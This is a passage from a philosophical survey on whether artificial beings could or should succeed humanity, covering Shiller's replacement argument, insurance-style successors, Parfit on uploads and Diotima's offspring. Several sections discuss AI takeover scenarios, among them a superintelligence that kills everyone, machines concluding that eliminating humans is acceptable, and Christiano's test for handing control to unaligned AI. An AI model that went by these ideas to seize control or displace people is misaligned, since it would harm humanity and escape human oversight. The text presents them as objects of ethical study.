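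On a *person-affecting view*, the calculation looks completely different. Replacement is worse for the 10 billion people who each lose a unit. If we don't replace humanity, the artificial beings never exist, so it isn't worse for them. This counts against replacement and leaves nothing on the other side, so someone who holds this view rejects the Future Beneficence Principle. (Some philosophers think that being created can benefit a person, and they could count the artificial beings' lives as a gain.)

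A person-affecting theorist's verdict depends entirely on how the last humans would fare. If they lost nothing, the theorist would have no objection. If Danaher is right that artificial offspring would make their makers' lives more meaningful, the last generation might even gain, and the theorist would then favour replacement without giving any weight to the 20 billion.

The coal example is a problem for this view. If an outcome can't be worse unless it is worse for someone, it is hard to say what is wrong with leaving a ruined climate to people who wouldn't otherwise have existed. Shiller presents the two principles together for this reason.

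On a view based on *attachment*, the table leaves out the most important thing, which is that humanity would be gone. Raising the artificial beings' welfare from 8 to 80 wouldn't bring it back. Someone who holds this view can agree that the 20 billion would have wonderful lives and that this would be good, but she denies that their well-being makes up for the loss. She also denies that we would lose little, since a loss of 1 unit of welfare doesn't measure what it means to lose humanity.

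Shiller looks for a valuable quality that humans have and artificial creatures couldn't. The only obvious one he finds is naturalness, and he thinks giving it so much weight would be ad hoc. But someone who treasures a family rug, as in Scheffler's example, needn't believe that it has a quality no other rug could have. Shiller would answer that attachments of this kind have also led people to favour their own race or sex. That is a good reason to be wary of such attachments, but it doesn't show that all of them are prejudices.

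### Who would have a complaint?

Contractualists judge an act by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject the principles that would allow it. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise people psychologically. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. In her view, extinction may wrong existing people but not those who are never born.

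If human beings who never exist have no complaint against us, neither do the 20 billion artificial beings we decide not to build, so this view takes away Shiller's reason for replacement. It also removes one of the main reasons to oppose him. If a generation freely chose to have artificial children and was happy about it, nobody would suffer pain, early death or trauma, so it is hard to see who could object. But people who minded being among the last humans would have a complaint, and a contractualist would have to take it seriously even if it came from a minority.

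A defender of Shiller could challenge the assumption that merely possible people have no claim to come into existence. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) object to it in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*. If they are right, possible artificial people presumably have such claims, but so do the human children who would be born if we rejected Shiller's proposal. Shiller would still have to explain why the children's claims should give way, whether because the artificial people would be better off or because there would be more of them.

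### Humanity as an end in itself

Frick (2017) argues in *On the survival of humanity* that humanity has *final value*, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not just because it is useful to someone. He thinks the appropriate response to this value is to sustain humanity into the future, and that our reason for doing so isn't to have as many happy lives as possible. Similarly, someone who values a great cathedral wants it to remain standing but doesn't need there to be more cathedrals.

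If Frick is right, Shiller can't justify ending humanity merely by showing that total welfare would be higher. But a defender of Shiller can reply that his artificial creatures would have everything that, according to Finneron-Burns, Frick mentions as giving humanity its value: the capacity for language and rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, a sense of history, and the ability to create art and science. Finneron-Burns adds that the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord would not necessarily object to such a replacement, because they care about what humans can do and not about the species as such. Ord would even count new kinds of moral agent as part of humanity.

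Frick could answer that a thing can have value because of certain qualities without being replaceable by anything else that has them. This seems a good answer, though it means his argument depends on something like the conservatism about value that Scheffler and Cohen defend.

Frick says that we can respect something's value without wanting more of it. Finneron-Burns agrees that this is true of the Great Sphinx, but she argues that humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if new members replace those that die. She concludes that respecting humanity's value must require us to create some more humans, and that Frick needs to say how many.

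Frick's argument is a strong objection to extinction but a much weaker one to keeping a token number of people, as Shiller suggests, and giving nearly everything we have to artificial beings. Suppose a million humans lived happily on an island, with their own universities and orchestras, while artificial beings used the rest of the planet. Humanity would survive and might well flourish, and Frick doesn't think its value gives us a reason to make it more numerous. Finneron-Burns's own view also rules out complete replacement. She thinks we should define humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, and suggests that we may care about human bodies because of the kinship we feel with our own kind.

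### Machines whose values we can't shape

Shiller assumes we could make artificial creatures wise, caring and free of our cruelty. Balistreri thinks programming a person's values in this way would be wrong because it would take away their chance to decide how to live. Education is different because a child can question what her parents taught her and reject it. But if artificial persons can do the same, we can't be sure they will turn out as we hope.

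Artificial beings might be especially hard to educate. Human children depend on their parents for years, which gives them time to become attached. A machine that was intelligent and self-sufficient from the beginning might not need its makers or have much interest in them. Balistreri thinks it would help if artificial children grew up gradually, perhaps by moving their memories into increasingly adult bodies.

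Artificial beings might still develop a morality of their own. Balistreri discusses the philosopher Regina Rini's suggestion that intelligent machines could reach moral conclusions we find repugnant, including that it is acceptable to eliminate humans. This could happen even if there are objective moral truths, because machines might understand them better than we do. For example, a machine might accept Shiller's premises but see no need to wait for volunteers. Rini thinks we should let machines reform morality. Balistreri disagrees, and concludes that if we can't influence machines' values through education and example, we should prevent them from becoming persons.

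Someone defending Shiller can give two answers. First, evolution made us jealous and aggressive without our consent, so it is not obvious that giving someone a kind disposition would violate their autonomy more than leaving their disposition to chance. Second, the Artificial Replacement Thesis applies only once we know how to design creatures with better lives. If we can't control what they will be like, the thesis doesn't yet require us to do anything.

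The second answer defends the thesis but doesn't refute Balistreri's advice. We probably couldn't find out whether we can shape such beings' values without creating some of them, and we might be unable to undo a mistake. Until we had good evidence that we could shape their values, someone who agreed with Shiller about the value of artificial lives could still agree with Balistreri that we shouldn't create them.

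### Reasons for people who don't share the hope

An impartial reason doesn't depend on what anyone hopes for. If Shiller is right about the value of artificial lives, people can't dismiss his argument just because they find the prospect of artificial heirs dismal.

Their unhappiness does count, though, because Shiller asks us to help future generations only when the sacrifice is comparatively small, and he says humanity would have to die out in relative comfort. Suppose the last humans lost confidence in the value of what they were doing, as Scheffler predicts, and each lost 4 units of welfare instead of 1. On a total view, replacement would still be well worth it, since a loss of 40 billion is much smaller than a gain of 110 billion. But people whose welfare had fallen from 5 to 1 would hardly be comfortable. Shiller's argument is therefore weakest in a society that doesn't already welcome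 artificial successors.

Toby Handfield expects the conflict to sharpen over time. He argues that the main reasons to prolong our species are partial and will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. Impartial reasons may also favour survival for now, but he thinks they will eventually favour ending the species sooner. Our descendants could then face a possibly tragic conflict between duties to the people and projects they love and an impartial duty to let humanity end.

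Shiller asks people to set such attachments aside as biases while they evaluate his argument. On Handfield's view, someone could do that, find the impartial case convincing, and still have a serious reason not to act on it. Shiller also allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may take precedence. A couple could accept all of his premises and have a human child anyway, and he does not think anyone should stop them.

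## Artificial successors as insurance against extinction

Unlike Shiller, who argues for ending humanity on purpose, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) want humanity to survive. In *Human Extinction and AI*, they propose artificial successors only in case it can't. They hold that human beings collectively have absolute intrinsic value because they are sentient, conscious and rational. Following the philosopher Guy Kahane, they add that if nothing beyond Earth has value, the end of life here might be the end of all value in the universe. They conclude that if extinction threatens, we should try to rescue at least part of what would be lost. This also assumes that some of humanity's value can outlast the people who have it.

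They have in mind slow threats, such as a worsening climate or a series of incurable epidemics. A nuclear war would leave no time to build successors, so people who feared one would have to keep a small number ready. They argue that we can't count on advanced AI to save us instead, because it might not find a vaccine for every virus, and even a brilliant remedy for the climate might take too long to carry out across the planet.

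### Copying people by imitation

The successors would be humanoid robots that learn to behave like us. In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021), a mother who fears that her daughter Josie will die orders a likeness of the girl and asks Klara, a robot companion, to study Josie closely enough to take her place. Lavazza and Vilaça imagine robots doing this for many people. A robot would learn a person's voice, posture, tastes and affections, and the person would supply memories as stories, images, sounds and smells. Lavazza and Vilaça stress in a reply to another commentator, Walter Glannon, that engineers would give an AI system extensive knowledge and the dispositions typical of human beings, rather than upload anyone's mind.

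Other robots would have an average human psychology with selected traits added, rather than being copies of particular people. Their memories would consist of typical human experiences and knowledge of our world.

Ishiguro's novel is less encouraging than the proposal it inspired. Josie recovers, and Klara comes to believe she could never have replaced Josie, because what made Josie special was in the people who loved her.

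### Choosing whom and what to copy

Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that anyone could build billions of such robots, so someone would have to decide whether to favour the young, exclude criminals or stop the rich from buying places. Priority might go to novelists or old people who have been through a great deal if the richest inner lives are the most valuable, or to moral heroes if good conduct matters most. But a population of kind and submissive Klaras might not do well, since living together sometimes takes toughness.

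The designers would also have to choose traits for every robot to share. Suggested traits include rationality, an aversion to harming others and a liking for what humans like, without our antisocial tendencies. Some philosophers object to engineering people's morals because it takes away their freedom to do wrong. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that the robots would be less free only compared with humans who no longer existed. They also admit that robots short of energy might still learn to fight over it.

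They would leave these choices to an "ultimate algorithm", a machine-learning system that experts would train in full view of the world. They argue that cultures and religions disagree too deeply to settle the matter by debate, that an emergency would leave little time, and that experts have biases. A mistake would also be permanent, because no humans would be left to correct it. They grant that a vote would better respect people's freedom, but add that people could vote to let the algorithm decide. They would want the algorithm to be explainable, treat groups fairly and work well in unfamiliar situations.

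An algorithm might work out which mix of people would best achieve a given aim, but somebody has to choose that aim. The proposed aim is for our successors to be "the best expression of the value of terrestrial life", but a monk and an entrepreneur would disagree about what that means. It would also be hard to check that the algorithm worked well in unfamiliar situations, because there has been no earlier human extinction to test it on.

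Even a successful algorithm might do harm, because a system trained on what people have admired so far could lock today's moral beliefs into machines that last indefinitely. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, raises this worry about handing power to AI in general. It favours AIs that think carefully about ethics and act on their conclusions, even when these are far from current practice. Robots that did this might become better than we are, but the algorithm would then determine less about them than its designers hoped.

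### What a robot that feels nothing could hand on

Lavazza and Vilaça think the robots would probably not be conscious. They accept that Kahane and the philosopher Peter Singer would probably value such beings only as a means to something else, but they think the robots would have a new kind of value, somewhere between instrumental and intrinsic. Robots could advance knowledge and act well without moral motives, as Klara might be doing when she gives up a component for Josie's sake. They might even restart life from chemicals, or speed up the evolution of simple organisms until beings like us existed again. Earth would then have kept part of its value and could later recover the rest.

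It isn't obvious what it means to pass on the value of people who no longer exist. If people are valuable because of their conscious lives, human generations have never passed that value on, just as a grandmother can teach a recipe but can't pass on her enjoyment of it. They have had children, whose lives are valuable in their own right. Robots that felt nothing could preserve our recipes and our science, but they could replace our lives with others of the same kind only by bringing back beings who feel. Those beings would need a habitable planet, and the robots would exist only because Earth had become uninhabitable for humans. If the robots succeeded, they could tell the new people about the old ones, which nobody could do after Kauppinen's Reset Event.

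In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on the proposal, Erler (2024) doubts that a world without consciousness would be worth much. He asks how many of us would want a much longer life if we had to spend the extra years like sleepwalkers, unaware of anything we did. We might play the piano brilliantly or finish an ambitious novel that neither we nor anyone else would ever consciously read. He thinks few people would accept. He also doubts the value of a world full of programs like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, making great advances in science and culture that nobody would be aware of.

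The sleepwalker example shows at most that such a life would do little for the person living it. Someone could refuse the extra years and still want machines to look after the world's libraries in case a conscious reader turned up, such as the visiting aliens Lavazza and Vilaça suggest. But the libraries would then be valuable mainly for the sake of readers who might never arrive.

Erler concludes that the argument works better as a case for creating *conscious* successors, so it is important to learn how to recognise them. One existing test checks whether a machine can think of itself as something other than its body, and how it handles ideas such as reincarnation. Lavazza and Vilaça admit that an advanced language model could easily pass it unless its training had been restricted, so passing would not show whether the machine felt anything.

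### Prevention or insurance

Erler also objects that people might do better to put the effort into preventing extinction. He grants that it would be irresponsible to make no plans for the worst case. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That’s Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, answer that we can do both, just as a careful person can still have insurance. They add that an AI built to rescue us could also go wrong and make a threat worse.

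Preventing extinction and building successors are compatible in principle, but they would compete for money and engineers. Suppose that humanity's future is worth 100 units of value and has a 10% chance of being lost. A project that cut the risk to 9% would add 1 unit in expectation. If the same money instead paid for successors who would preserve 5 units after extinction, it would add 0.5 in expectation, and if they would preserve 50, it would add 5. With these invented numbers, insurance is the better use of the money only if the successors would preserve more than a tenth of humanity's value. Someone who shared Erler's doubts about unconscious successors might well think they would preserve less than that.

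### When the threat is itself an AI

Artificial successors are least reliable as insurance if the danger comes from a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of such successors might stop the superintelligence. Erler replies that people who could build this network would already have worked out how to make AI safe, so we would expect the network to prevent human extinction too.

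A superintelligence that had killed everyone might also take the computers the successors ran on. Erler cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that almost any superintelligence would want more computing power, whatever its final goal. It might still leave the successors alone, since it need not have anything against them, but Erler says they would be poor insurance if their survival depended on its decision.

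Lavazza and Vilaça also answer that the superintelligence could itself be a "super-successor". Humans would have created and educated it, so it would contain much of what we had been and done. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother but had both good and bad descendants.

Erler finds this unlikely, at least in the standard scenarios, where the AI typically isn't conscious and uses means we never intended to pursue a goal we gave it. For instance, it might give everyone cancer to find a cure as fast as possible. We would have designed it as a tool, so we have little reason to expect it to have the qualities we want in an heir. In their reply, Lavazza and Vilaça object to calling such an AI "rogue", because the word suggests dishonesty when the AI has only stopped serving human interests. They may be right about the word, but the AI could still be a terrible heir without being dishonest.

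### Deserving kindness and deserving the future

Not every AI that displaced us would resemble Erler's. In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked when we should be glad to hand the future to an *unaligned* AI, one that pursues its own aims instead of trying to do what we want.

He separates two properties that compassionate people may confuse. An AI may be able to suffer, in which case how we treat it matters. It may also want things that we would be glad to see happen. An AI can have either property without the other, as these examples show.

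| | We would be glad if it got what it wanted | We would not be glad |
|---|---|---|
| Its welfare counts | Artificial people who love music and treat others kindly | A machine that can suffer but wants only to make paperclips |
| Its welfare doesn't count | An unfeeling robot that works to bring back conscious life | An unfeeling machine that gives everyone cancer to study it |

We should treat an AI that only wants to make paperclips kindly, but that is no reason to give it control of the planet. Christiano thinks an AI's aims matter more for the long-run future than its capacity to suffer, because those aims would determine what happened to everything else. Bradley and Saad (2025) also treat these as separate problems in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*. They hold that acceptable AI development must avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating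 systems that merit moral concern.

When people expect to be happy with whatever AI chooses to do, Christiano thinks they are picturing it as a child. He finds it just as accurate to compare AI to a company, and it is far from obvious that we should welcome an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxy to maximise its profits. Engineers may also learn to make AI that seems sympathetic, and anyone who opposed giving it control would then look like a monster.

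However, an unaligned AI's values need not be alien. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* speculates that many people expect little good from unaligned AI because they picture something like the paperclip machine. An AI that had learned from human writing might want more familiar things, although it could also learn to describe our values without sharing them.

Christiano counts an AI as a good successor only if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If the aligned AI's future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor must offer a future worth more than 90.

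He argues that some unaligned minds would meet this standard. Suppose we simulated evolution until a civilisation appeared inside the simulation, checked that its members would do the same for others, and then gave them control of our world. If every civilisation did this, they would in effect swap worlds, and he thinks that would be better for everyone than a 10% risk of extinction. He concedes that this is a hopelessly impractical way to build an AI, but uses the example to show that a mind could be a worthy successor without being built to do what we want.

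He guessed at the time that unaligned AI would recover about 25% of the value we would lose by failing to build an aligned one, but thought more reflection could move this estimate to zero or above 90%. He therefore treats good successors as a backup to aligned AI, which would let people take their time before doing anything irreversible.

### The killing and the absence afterwards

Christiano is mostly concerned with what an AI would do with the rest of the universe, so an AI could pass his test after killing everyone on Earth. Torres asks how bad such an extinction would be, and sorts the answers by how they judge the process of going extinct and the state of being extinct:

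- On *equivalence views*, such as Narveson's, only the process can be bad, so it matters whether a superintelligence killed everyone or persuaded them, with good arguments, to stop having children. Torres holds a qualified version of this view.
- On *further-loss views*, such as Sidgwick's, the state is bad too. Many who hold such views think the loss of the future far worse than billions of painful deaths.
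- On *pro-extinctionist views*, the state would be better than our continued existence, for example because it would end human suffering. Most people who hold such views still condemn killing anyone to bring it about.

Torres doesn't apply these views to the insurance proposal, but successors would serve very different purposes under each. On a further-loss view, they could make up for some of the loss if they had good lives or continued our science. On an equivalence view, there is no further loss to make up for, but successors could still make the process of going extinct less terrible. Torres thinks that people who knew they were the last might feel a despair that ordinary catastrophes don't cause, and a robot might relieve some of it by promising a dying woman that it would look after her garden and letters.

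Torres also warns that broad definitions of "human" can hide the loss. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, for example, count as human any descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, even non-biological ones. Two people could then agree that we must prevent human extinction while one of them is trying to build the machines that would replace us.

### Consolation and justification

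In a footnote, Torres objects to the "digital eugenics" that Lavazza and Vilaça explore. Vilaça (2026) protests in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments* that he and Lavazza never advocated extinction or replacement. They asked only what would be better than doing nothing if extinction were imminent and irreversible. He adds that Torres elsewhere defines digital eugenicists as people who want to do away with biology, which he and Lavazza do not. This answers the charge under that definition, but their plan would still involve deciding whose traits are worth copying, which may be enough to remind people of eugenics.

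Vilaça's defence relies on the difference between successors as a consolation for extinction and successors as a justification for it. Fire insurance can console a family whose house has burned down, but it gives them no reason to burn the house down unless the insurer would pay more than the house is worth to them. Similarly, when Scheffler says that nonhuman persons might console us somewhat, he is imagining that humanity is dying out anyway.

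Unfeeling robots would preserve only part of humanity's value, so Lavazza and Vilaça can say that gaining such successors would never be worth our extinction. They would find this harder to say about conscious successors. In the same paper, they write that if we could create consciousness artificially, we might consider a major project of "replacement/replication" to produce a more just and less violent society. They consider this totally unattainable today, and in their reply to Erler they say that they don't want successors as a way to speed up our extinction. But making the successors conscious, as Erler advises, would make them a better consolation for extinction and would also make replacing us more attractive to anyone who judged only by total value.

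Someone who finds consolation in the idea of successors, but doesn't think it justifies replacing us, therefore needs a reason against replacement that would still apply if the successors were better than us. Scheffler and Cohen defend one such reason, conservatism about value. The rights of people alive now provide another, at least against killing or coercing them. Lavazza and Vilaça could appeal to either reason, but in their central argument they describe humanity's value as something successors can carry, which doesn't by itself explain why better carriers shouldn't take over.

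Insurance can also make people careless. Some people check the wiring less often once their house is insured. Similarly, a government that believed its robots would preserve most of what mattered might take risks with a virus or a new AI system that it would otherwise have refused.

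## Machines as humanity's children, and whether we would survive in them

Lavazza and Vilaça want artificial successors only as a last resort. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected them in any case and looked forward to them. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that humanity's "own artificial progeny" would usurp it, but insisted that this would not be oblivion. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, took up the idea in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), and answered the title's question with "Yes, but they will be our children."

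Moravec calls the machines our children because they would inherit our knowledge. Humans pass on both genes and a growing stock of knowledge, kept in brains, libraries and computers. When someone dies, most of their genes live on in relatives, but much of what they learned is lost. Machines that could build and improve themselves would carry on the culture "without us, and without the genes that built us".

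Minsky expects medicine to lead to the same machines. Surgeons already replace some worn-out organs, and he thinks they will eventually be able to replace the rest. Swapping your brain for another would destroy the knowledge that makes you who you are, so he proposes extending the brain and replacing it part by part. By the end we will have made ourselves into machines, so he sees little sense in talking about "us" and "them".

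### Two promises

Moravec and Minsky promise two different things, that individual people could move into machines and that machines that were never any particular person could carry on humanity. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) does not separate the two when he writes that humanity will have produced a worthy successor or transformed itself, depending on your point of view. The difference matters a good deal to someone who hopes to be there in person, because only the first promise includes her own survival.

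Moravec (1989) hoped to take part in the machines' future himself. In *After Life*, he admits he would be disappointed to see our artificial progeny upstage us. He says a long life would lose much of its point if we spent it listening to machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. So even he doesn't think that having such children is enough to share in their lives.

Minsky's closing lines depend only on the second promise. He says we owe our minds to every creature that took part in the struggle of evolution, and that our job is to see that all this work doesn't end in meaningless waste. This is moving, but it is a weak argument for machines. Those creatures were trying to eat and breed, not to produce us, so it is hard to see why we would owe them a continuation. If we do, human descendants would meet that obligation just as well, as long as there are any.

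The word "children" also suggests more affection than Moravec's plans contain. In his 1994 talk, automated companies pay taxes that support a retired human race. The machines can't vote, and he expects people to have few qualms about keeping even very superior ones in bondage, since engineers could build them to enjoy it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (The New Atlantis, 2003), Charles Rubin doubts that the machines would feel much for us either. He says that if evolution is the model, a defeated competitor is more likely to be called "prey" than "parent".

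### What it would take to survive in a machine

If the machines do have minds, whether you could survive as one of them still depends on what you are. Moravec's *Dualism Through Reductionism* contrasts two answers. On the *body identity* view, you are the stuff of your body, so a machine copy of you is an impostor. On the *pattern identity* view, which Moravec holds, you are the pattern and process going on in your head and body, and you survive wherever that process continues.

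He compares a person to the message "I am not jelly", which passes from his brain through a keyboard into many printed books and is still one message. The comparison assumes that a person can be copied and remain one person in the same way, which is what he needs to show. If a person were copied, each of the two resulting people would have a life to lose, unlike two printed copies of a message.

Derek Parfit, in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, offers a way to think about successors without first settling whether a copy would be you. The philosopher Alex Byrne explains his view in Boston Review. It uses two relations:

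- *Psychological connectedness* is a direct link between mental states at different times. At noon on the beach you decide to leave at sunset, and at dusk you act on that decision. In the evening you remember the hot sand.
- *Psychological continuity* is a chain of overlapping links, which Byrne compares to a long strip made by gluing short strips of paper together. An old man may remember nothing of being five, but he remembers being forty, and at forty he remembered being twenty.

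Connectedness comes in degrees. You have far more direct links to yourself last week than to yourself thirty years ago.

Parfit imagines a surgeon who transplants the two halves of your brain into two new bodies. Both of the people who wake up, Lefty and Righty, have your memories and intentions. They can't both be you, because you are one person. So Parfit says that you survive only if your psychology continues in a single line, and that you don't survive this operation.

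Now suppose you could bribe a nurse to drop one half of your brain on the floor. Only one person would then continue your mental life, so you would survive, but paying her seems absurd when the bribe would only keep the other person from ever waking up. Parfit concludes that what matters is that your psychology continues, in you or in someone else, rather than identity. This made his own death seem less bad to him, since we all have weaker links of the same kind to friends and relatives, who share some of our beliefs and sometimes carry out our plans.

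Animalists object that a human being is an animal, which was once a fetus with no psychology and could outlive its mind, so no machine could be you. But Byrne points out that the division argument applies on their view too. The animal doesn't survive the operation either, yet nothing of value seems to be lost. An animalist can therefore accept that an upload wouldn't be her and still think it would give her most of what she wanted from survival.

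### A gradual upload

In Moravec's best-known procedure, you are awake while a robot surgeon scans the top layer of your brain and writes a program that behaves like it. You can press a button to let the program take over from the tissue. If you notice no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and repeats the process on the next layer. Eventually your skull is empty, your old body dies, and the program wakes up in a new one.

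Minsky thinks such a copy needn't be exact, because each part of the brain has evolved to be insensitive to most of the fine detail in the others. He also thinks we remember less than we suppose. Experiments reviewed by Thomas Landauer suggest that people retain at most about 2 bits per second. At that rate, a person learning twelve hours a day for a century would retain about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. This estimate covers only what people can reproduce in tests, which may not be all that makes up a person.

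If the upload has your memories and intentions, and there is only one of it, it preserves everything that matters on Parfit's view. But the button test shows only that the program can do the tissue's work, not that anyone will be conscious when the last layer has gone. The program sends the rest of your brain the same signals as the tissue did, so you would report no difference even if some of your experience had faded.

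An upload would also change. Moravec expects it to think a thousand times faster, alter its own capacity for boredom and trade memories with other minds until it mostly remembers other people's experiences. If a mind lost 1% of its remaining links to its original self with each year it experienced, an ordinary person would still have about half of them after seventy years. An upload thinking a thousand times faster would have about 0.004% left after one calendar year.

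Each day's changes could be small enough to preserve continuity, but they would eventually leave almost no direct links to the person who entered the operating room. Rubin quotes a concession in *Mind Children* that even immortals must "die bit by bit" to keep up with their competitors, and that the main benefit of moving into a machine is to coddle human sentimentality for a while. So the promise to individuals gradually becomes the promise to humanity. The woman who had the operation would end up with a remote descendant, even though nobody had died along the way.

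### A copy

A scan might leave the original alive, or an engineer might store the scan as a backup. Moravec holds that two copies are one person until their experiences diverge, so destroying either one right after the copying kills nobody, but destroying one after a year is murder. Parfit would agree that each copy has what matters in survival, but he wouldn't say that both are you.

How much of you a backup would save depends on when you were scanned. If you make a backup on Monday and die on Friday, the copy lacks four days of your life. Moravec thinks most of you would be saved, and that any terror you still felt would be left over from a time when people had only one copy. That is plausible for four days. But suppose a widower of seventy made his backup at thirty, before he met his wife. The copy would have his childhood memories and youthful ambitions but no knowledge of her, and he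 is now only loosely connected to the young man it would save.

### A child and a pupil

On Parfit's view, genes don't matter in themselves, so an adopted daughter can continue her mother's psychology as well as a biological daughter can. Neither continues it very far, though. A daughter may share her mother's politics, turns of phrase and impatience, but she knows her mother's early life only from stories. If she carries out her mother's plans, she does so as a favour or because she has made them her own.

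The links between teacher and pupil are like those between parent and child, but a pupil may inherit more in one part of life. A cellist who teaches the same student for fifteen years, for example, might pass on a way of hearing a musical phrase that her own son has never noticed.

Children and pupils seem too weakly connected to you for their lives to count as your survival. Shared beliefs can't be enough, since a rival in your field may share more of your beliefs than anyone in your family does. Although children and pupils can take up your work, they don't remember your life from the inside or experience your decisions as ones they made earlier. The boundary of survival is vague, because if people could transfer memories as Moravec imagines, a pupil could acquire one of her teacher's memories, then a hundred, then nearly all of them. But real children and pupils are nowhere near that boundary.

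### An AI trained on human writing

Moravec also describes a computer, worn like a pair of glasses, that watches and listens through the prime of your life. It learns to anticipate your every response until it can fool your friends on the phone, and when you die it takes over your responsibilities. He considers this another way to transfer a mind. On Parfit's view, whether it is depends on what the machine has learned. If something in it works as your memories and intentions did, it comes close to being a copy of you. But if it says "I remember that beach" only because you would have said so, it is a very good imitation, and Schwitzgebel's doubts about mimicry apply.

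A model trained on the writing of millions of people has a much weaker link to any one of them. It learns from what they wrote down, which leaves out most of what they experienced. If you wrote a million words in your life and the training text contained ten trillion, your share would be one ten-millionth. Your influence on the model may be even smaller than that, because other people will have written much the same things, so the model would have learned most of them without you. People who never wrote anything contribute at most what others recorded about them.

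In Parfit's division case, one person's whole mental life continues in two people, whereas training combines only parts of millions of people's mental lives in one system.

| Successor | Your memories from the inside | Your intentions | Your beliefs, tastes and skills | How much of what matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual upload | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all at first, then less and less |
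| Copy | All up to the scan | All up to the scan | All up to the scan | Depends on the date of the scan |
| Child | None | Those she adopts | Some | Little |
| Pupil | None | Those about shared work | Many, in one field | Little, except in that field |
| AI trained on many people's writing | None | None as its own | Traces | Almost none |

The verdicts on machines assume that machines have minds. Engineers could also train a model mainly on one person's diaries and letters, which would make it more like the mimic.

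The second promise is more plausible. A model trained on much of what people have written could use more of our languages, proofs and jokes than any child can. If "humanity" refers to capacities and achievements, as Finneron-Burns suggests it may, humanity might continue in such a machine. But a culture can outlast everyone who made it, as Latin literature has.

### Living on through concern

In *Surviving death*, Mark Johnston (2010) argues that good people literally survive in later human beings, and that this requires no transfer of memories. He starts by denying that there are persisting selves. In his view, when you wake up, a point of view opens that feels like the same self as yesterday's, much as a rapid series of still pictures looks like one person crossing a room.

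Johnston thinks that if no self settles which future person you will be, your pattern of concern does. Byrne illustrates this with two communities. The Transporters treat whoever steps out of a teleporter as themselves, while the Luddites regard that person as a replica. Johnston holds that each group is right about its own members. A Luddite child kidnapped and raised by the Transporters could become able to survive teleportation. So, on his view, someone who gave other people's interests the same weight as her own would live on in the people who came after her.

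Few people meet this condition. Luper, in *Review of Mark Johnston, Surviving Death*, explains that Johnston distinguishes good people from extremely good ones. Good people care that individual personality flourishes after they die, which helps them see past their own deaths, but only the extremely good survive. A woman devoted to her family and her town who also helps any stranger she meets still falls short of full impartiality. Luper observes that nearly everyone will therefore share the fate of the wicked. He adds that even good people can take only limited comfort in those who outlive them, because they will mind those people's deaths too.

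Caring about someone as you care about yourself also seems unlikely to make you that person. Many parents would die for a son without expecting to survive as him. Johnston has since changed his mind. *Surviving Death, Again* (Johnston, 2024) argues that survival doesn't consist wholly in bodily or psychological connections, and requires the same "embodied will" to persist. On this view, your present body isn't essential to you, but an upload with all your memories might still not be you, because it might lack that will.

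Johnston argued in 2010 that good people live on in humankind, but his argument would also allow them to live on in people who aren't human. To live on in this way, someone must care impartially about others' interests. If a machine could suffer or be glad, someone who ignored its interests because it was made of silicon would not be fully impartial. A machine that felt nothing might have no interests for a good person to share, however much of her work it continued. Hens also have interests, so Johnston would have to say either that only persons count or that good people live on in hens too.

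Johnston's earlier view is awkward for anyone who hopes to survive in machines *because* they inherit her culture. On that view, an extremely good person would live on just as fully in the people of Kauppinen's Reset Event, who received nothing from her. Someone who cares more about heirs shaped by her isn't impartial, so she doesn't survive in anyone. Johnston's view makes survival depend on whom you care about, whereas Parfit's makes it depend on what the successor receives from you.

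### Diotima's ladder of offspring

The idea that we share in immortality through what we leave behind is much older than computers. In Plato's *Symposium*, Socrates recounts a lesson from Diotima, a wise woman who may be Plato's invention. She argues that love is the desire to possess the good forever, and so is also a desire for immortality. Mortal creatures can't be immortal as the gods are, but they can leave something new in place of the old. She claims this is why even weak animals will die for their young, and why Achilles risked death for fame.

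Diotima says that some people are pregnant in soul rather than in body. Their offspring include Homer's poems and Solon's laws, and she thinks anyone would prefer these to ordinary children because they have kept their parents' memory alive for longer. A teacher who helps to form a noble soul also has offspring of this kind.

Diotima thinks a single life also lasts by replacement. A man's hair, flesh and bones are always changing, and so are his opinions and desires. Even his knowledge slips away, and he has to renew it by recollection. If she is right, the old man continues the boy as a son continues his father, and the two cases may differ only in degree.

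This view is close to Parfit's, and degrees of connection matter here too. Within a life, the replacement is gradual and memory links many of its stages, but no memory links Homer to the *Iliad*. Diotima says only that mortals *partake* of immortality, which is much less than surviving.

An artificial mind would combine her two kinds of offspring. It would be made out of human thought, like a poem or a code of laws, and it could have offspring of its own, like a child. But it would not be the people who made it, just as the *Iliad* would not be Homer even if it could think.

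### Having an heir without becoming one

Byrne mentions a test that helps distinguish surviving in a successor from merely having one. A Transporter who learns that the person stepping out on Mars will win a million dollars eagerly steps in, while a Luddite thinks somebody else will get the money.

If you expected to wake up as an upload tomorrow and learned that it would be in agony, you would dread the agony as your own. Learning that your daughter would be in agony after your death might upset you even more, but you wouldn't brace yourself to feel it. The strength of your concern for her doesn't show that you survive in her. Minsky's phrase is therefore less comforting than it seems, because children are our clearest example of people we can love more than ourselves without becoming them.

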